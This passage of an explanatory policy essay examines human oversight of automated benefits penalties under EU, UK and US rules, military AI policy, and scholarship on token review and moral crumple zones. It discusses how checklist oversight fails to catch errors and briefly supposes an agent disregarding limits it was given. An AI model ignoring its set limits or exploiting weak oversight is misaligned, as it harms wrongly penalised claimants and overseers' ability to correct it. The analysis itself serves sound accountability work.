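The judgment applies when the recipient "draws strongly" on a score, but it does not define how strongly. A score that leads to refusal in almost all cases is enough, but it is unclear whether one that decides half of them would be. The case also involved two organisations, whereas the benefits agency runs its own agent and cannot blame an outsider for withholding the reasons. The judgment more closely fits an agency that buys risk scores from a supplier and always follows them. For an agency with its own agent, a court would ask more directly whether the official took any real part in the decision.

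The penalty may be legal even if the official did not consider the case carefully. According to the court, Article 22 is a prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it, but national law can authorise an exception, and the GDPR's recitals mention monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as an example. Such a law has to minimise errors, prevent discrimination, and let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision. Article 22 therefore guarantees the claimant that a legislature has approved the automated penalty and that a person will look at it on request, but not that an official will consider it carefully beforehand.

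Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised a European Commission proposal that it said would stop the article from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop that change. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and negotiations follow (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The existing Article 22 stands until those negotiations produce a new law.

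### British and American rules

The UK inherited Article 22 and then loosened it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now generally let software alone make significant decisions about people, as long as they tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

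Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and an organisation judging this must consider how far profiling produced the result. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, says in its guidance on AI and data protection that human review must be active, not just a token gesture. Reviewers should weigh the recommendation against the other information available and have the authority and competence to go against it.

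In the UK, an automated decision is usually allowed whether or not an official's involvement was "meaningful", so the word mostly determines whether the claimant gets the safeguards. This gives an agency a reason to exaggerate what its officials do. If it can present the ten-second click as meaningful, it no longer owes the claimant the special notice and review that go with an automated penalty. A safer policy would offer notice and review in every case.

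The United States has no general counterpart to Article 22. The main current rule for federal agencies is Office of Management and Budget memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who work with it, and provide suitable human oversight. People affected by a decision should have a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to meet these conditions or stop using the system, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver.

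The American memorandum's "principal basis" test resembles the CJEU's "draws strongly" test. But a decision can be unlawful under the CJEU's test, and the affected person can challenge it in court. The memorandum is a White House instruction to federal agencies. Claimants generally cannot sue to enforce it, a later administration can withdraw it, and it does not bind state bodies such as Michigan's unemployment agency.

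### The ten-second confirmation under each rule

| Rules | What matters | The official's ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The agent's purpose, and whether people can oversee it effectively | The click does not make the agent less risky in law, but no rule sets a minimum time |
| EU data protection law | Whether the decision rests solely on automated processing | Probably yes, so a law must authorise the penalty and protect the claimant |
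| UK data protection law | Whether a person was meaningfully involved | Probably not, so the agency may proceed but owes the claimant the safeguards |
| US federal memorandum | Whether the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision | Yes, so the agency must test the system, train its staff and offer an appeal |

The entries include the word "probably" because the time alone is not conclusive. The official may have spent an hour on the file the day before and come back only to confirm. The official's whole record can give a court or regulator much better evidence of token review than one fast click. Suppose the official has handled 2,000 recommendations in about ten seconds each and rejected 4. An audit then finds that 8% of the confirmed penalties are wrong, affecting about 160 people. Even if all 4 rejections were correct, the official caught at most 4 of about 164 errors.

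Agencies can run such a check themselves, but none of these rules clearly requires one. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. The benefits agency would pass a checklist because it has a trained official, an override button and a written procedure. It would fail an experiment in which a manager planted 50 wrong recommendations and the official confirmed 49. A regulator that accepts the checklist will mostly be measuring how well agencies handle paperwork.

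### Weapons and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

US military policy is also vague about what a person must do. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop. A commander may exercise judgement by choosing the type of target and the area and hours in which a weapon may operate, and then let the weapon select targets by itself.

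The directive relies more on review before use. It requires realistic testing of weapons, and senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them. Some systems are exempt from that senior review, including supervised ones that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. The wording is flexible because an operator cannot assess an incoming rocket in half a second, whereas a strike planned over days leaves time for a lawyer to review it. But the word "appropriate" also lets the department judge its own compliance. Human Rights Watch's test is whether supervision is too limited to matter, and that standard is harder to meet through paperwork alone.

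A 2026 court case arose from a disagreement over who may set limits on the military's use of AI. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its AI model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

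The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. But in August a court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

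The military and Anthropic each have a serious argument about control. Armed forces answer to elected leaders, Congress and the courts, while Anthropic is unelected. A military that depends on a supplier's model also has reason to worry if the supplier can change the model's behaviour. But a developer may know better than its customer where a model fails, and a vague duty of "appropriate" judgement gives the developer little assurance that the customer will take those weaknesses into account. Companies are also ordinarily free to refuse to supply a product for a certain use.

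The rulings concern the government's power to designate a supplier and its motive for doing so. They do not establish how much human judgement the use of a weapon requires. If the legislature wrote that requirement into law, the requirement would not have to depend on a company's terms of service or a department's reading of "appropriate".

### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and found two faults. People mostly cannot do what the policies expect, such as spotting a bad prediction and correcting it without adding new errors. The policies also make flawed systems look acceptable, because they assume that people can do this. An agency can buy an unreliable fraud model that it could not defend on its merits, add an official and describe the result as human decision-making.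 Green also objects that this moves responsibility from the agency's leaders and suppliers to the staff who work with the software.

Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before an agency uses an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and approve or reject it. For the benefits agency, the evidence might be a trial in which officials judge several hundred old cases, some with wrong recommendations, under the time pressure of real work.

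How well people oversee automated systems depends on the conditions. Michigan's investigators took part in thousands of false fraud findings, while the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County noticed many scores that were too low. This mixed record weakens Green's general claim that people are bad at oversight, but it supports Green's proposal for a trial, because an agency cannot tell beforehand which of the two cases it will resemble.

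The proposal has drawbacks. A trial takes months, during which mistakes continue under the old process, and nobody required similar proof that officials without software were fair. The Florida police who fined minority drivers more for the same speed would have failed such a test. Staff who know they are in a trial may also be more careful than they are a year later. These are good reasons to keep the trial small, compare its results with current practice and repeat it, but not to impose thousands of penalties without one. The US memorandum already requires testing before use. It also calls for agencies to consult the public, but does not require them to get the public's approval.

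### What the person is for

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price criticise lawmakers for adding a person to a system because people are good at something software does badly, such as understanding context. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers expect the combination to have the strengths of both, but it can have the weaknesses of both instead, as when a tired official approves a faulty calculation.

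Crootof and colleagues list roles that a person might have in such a system. They include correcting errors, keeping things running when the software fails, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the people affected, taking responsibility, and simply slowing the process down. Laws rarely state which of these they want. The roles need different arrangements, as the €600 penalty shows:

| What the official is there to do | What the official needs |
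|---|---|
| Correct errors | The original wage records, time to read them, and the power to reject the penalty |
| Treat the claimant with respect | A conversation with the claimant before the decision |
| Give reasons | An accurate record of why the agent recommended the penalty |
| Slow the process down | Perhaps no official at all, since a 14-day waiting period would do the same |
| Take responsibility | Enough control over the decision to make that fair |

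The ten-second click achieves none of these, although the agency could claim any of them. Crootof and colleagues recommend that lawmakers treat the person and the machine as one system when they regulate, as engineers do when they design controls around the people who use them. Such a law for the benefits agency could state that the official's job is to correct errors, limit the number of cases per hour and require the agency to publish the share of errors the official catches.

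It would be hard to write such details for every use of AI into one statute. Article 14's vague wording has the advantage of covering both a hospital scanner and a benefits agent. The details fit better in the rules for each field, where the regulator knows what an error looks like and how long it takes to find one.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame for an accident with an automated system, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as the front of a car protects the people inside by crumpling in a crash.

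One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators misunderstood the situation and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, which made the accident worse. The control room display had misled them, which is easy to overlook when their mistake is called human error.

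Operators can also share fault with others. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. US investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, that the software did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had a duty to watch the road, but Uber had given one person hours of monitoring in which almost nothing happened. Punishing only the driver would not have corrected the software or the working conditions.

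The benefits official is in a similar position. If the agency expects 2,000 confirmations in an eight-hour day, it allows about 14 seconds for each. An official who took five minutes per case would finish 96 and leave 1,904 waiting. If a newspaper then reports that the agency fined an innocent person, the agency can reply that a trained official confirmed the penalty. However, it cannot fairly treat the error as the official's personal failure, because it set the workload that limited how carefully the official could check each case.

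### Replies to the critics

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, addresses many of these criticisms in its 2025 paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. It accepts that a person's presence does not by itself prevent harm, but sees this as a reason to improve oversight rather than abandon it. It looks for improvements in how the system is designed, how the work is organised, and the training and authority of the people who do it.

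This reply is persuasive for an organisation that wants its oversight to work. It is less convincing for the kind of agency that concerns Green, which wants an official mainly for appearances. Such an agency can buy a training course for show, just as it can buy an override button, so someone outside the agency has to measure the results. The reply leaves that part of Green's proposal open.

Another argument for oversight rules is that they give people a basis for challenging decisions. Even a badly designed duty lets a lawyer ask who looked at the case, what they saw and how long it took. Without the duty, the agency could answer that nobody looked and nobody had to. The argument holds only if the agency records these details and the claimant can get access to them. The AI Act goes some way towards this. Gardhouse and colleagues note that people affected by certain high-risk decisions will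 be able to demand a clear explanation of the system's role.

### Who answers for a wrong penalty

Suppose the €600 penalty was a mistake because the agent averaged the claimant's wages over a whole quarter, as Michigan's system did. The official, the agency, the developer and the manager who set the agent's limits could each be responsible.

The official is an obvious person to hold responsible for an error because their name is on the decision. This is fair if the file contained a payslip that disproved the accusation, the official had time to open it, and they could reject the penalty without asking anyone. If any of these conditions was missing, blaming the official makes them a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

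The agency is the natural party to compensate the claimant because it chose the agent, the workload and the level of staffing, and it can repay the money. But an agency can pay compensation out of public funds for years without any of its managers having to explain why the errors continue. It may not know the cause if the supplier keeps the details of the model secret.

The developer should answer for an error if the agent broke a limit it was supposed to follow, or if the instructions left out a known weakness. Under EU rules, an agency that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or gives an ordinary one a high-risk purpose, can take on the provider's duties. Baum and colleagues consider it unsettled whether writing detailed limits for an agent counts as a substantial modification. If it did, an agency would, perversely, take on more legal risk by supervising its agent carefully.

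Baum and colleagues focus on the person who sets the limits, whom they call the principal. They hold this person to "strict moral answerability", a concept from the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, a co-author of the paper. An answerable person owes an explanation to the people whose interests the limits should have protected. This duty is strict because it does not depend on fault, so the manager owes the claimant an answer even if the limits were sensible and nobody could have foreseen the error.

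Being answerable is not the same as being to blame. The manager can reply in several ways:

- justify the decision, by arguing that the penalty was correct after all;
- offer an excuse, by admitting that the limits were inadequate but explaining why nobody could reasonably have known;
- show that preventing this kind of harm was not part of the manager's role;
- deny that the agent caused the harm;
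- acknowledge the mistake and apologise.

The manager deserves blame only if they can neither justify nor excuse what happened. A manager who had read about Michigan's averaging error and still allowed the method would have no good excuse.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for what they had an opportunity to avoid. If the manager could not have foreseen the error, they had no such opportunity, and demanding an answer seems unfair. Kiener replies that the manager had no chance to stop this particular penalty but did have an earlier chance to take precautions against wrong penalties in general, for example by forbidding the agent to use averaged wages. Anyone who sends an agent to act on other people has that earlier chance. This reply supports a duty to explain well, but it would be a weak basis for dismissing or fining the manager.

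Baum and colleagues expect the problem to be too many responsible people, whereas critics of AI often fear a "responsibility gap", in which the machine causes harm that no person controlled or foresaw. They argue that one person's greater responsibility need not reduce another's. If the manager allowed averaging and the developer's agent ignored a payslip it had been told to read, the manager and the developer each owe the claimant a full answer.

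This closes the gap in theory, but it can leave the claimant going from office to office. Baum and colleagues treat the order in which the parties must answer as a question of governance and leave compensation to the law. Their account also covers only a single person who supervises one or more agents, not institutions or several people who share the task. That is a serious limitation for enforcement, where a legislature writes the rule, a ministry buys the agent, a manager sets the limits and an official confirms the result.

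A workable order of responsibility for public bodies would start with the agency, because the claimant knows where to find it and cannot be expected to find out who made the mistake. The agency would cancel the penalty, return the €600 and pay for losses such as a missed rent payment. The manager would then explain in writing why the limits allowed averaged wages. If the log showed that the agent had disregarded a limit, the agency would claim the cost back from the developer. The official would have to answer for taking only ten seconds only if the agency had allowed more time.
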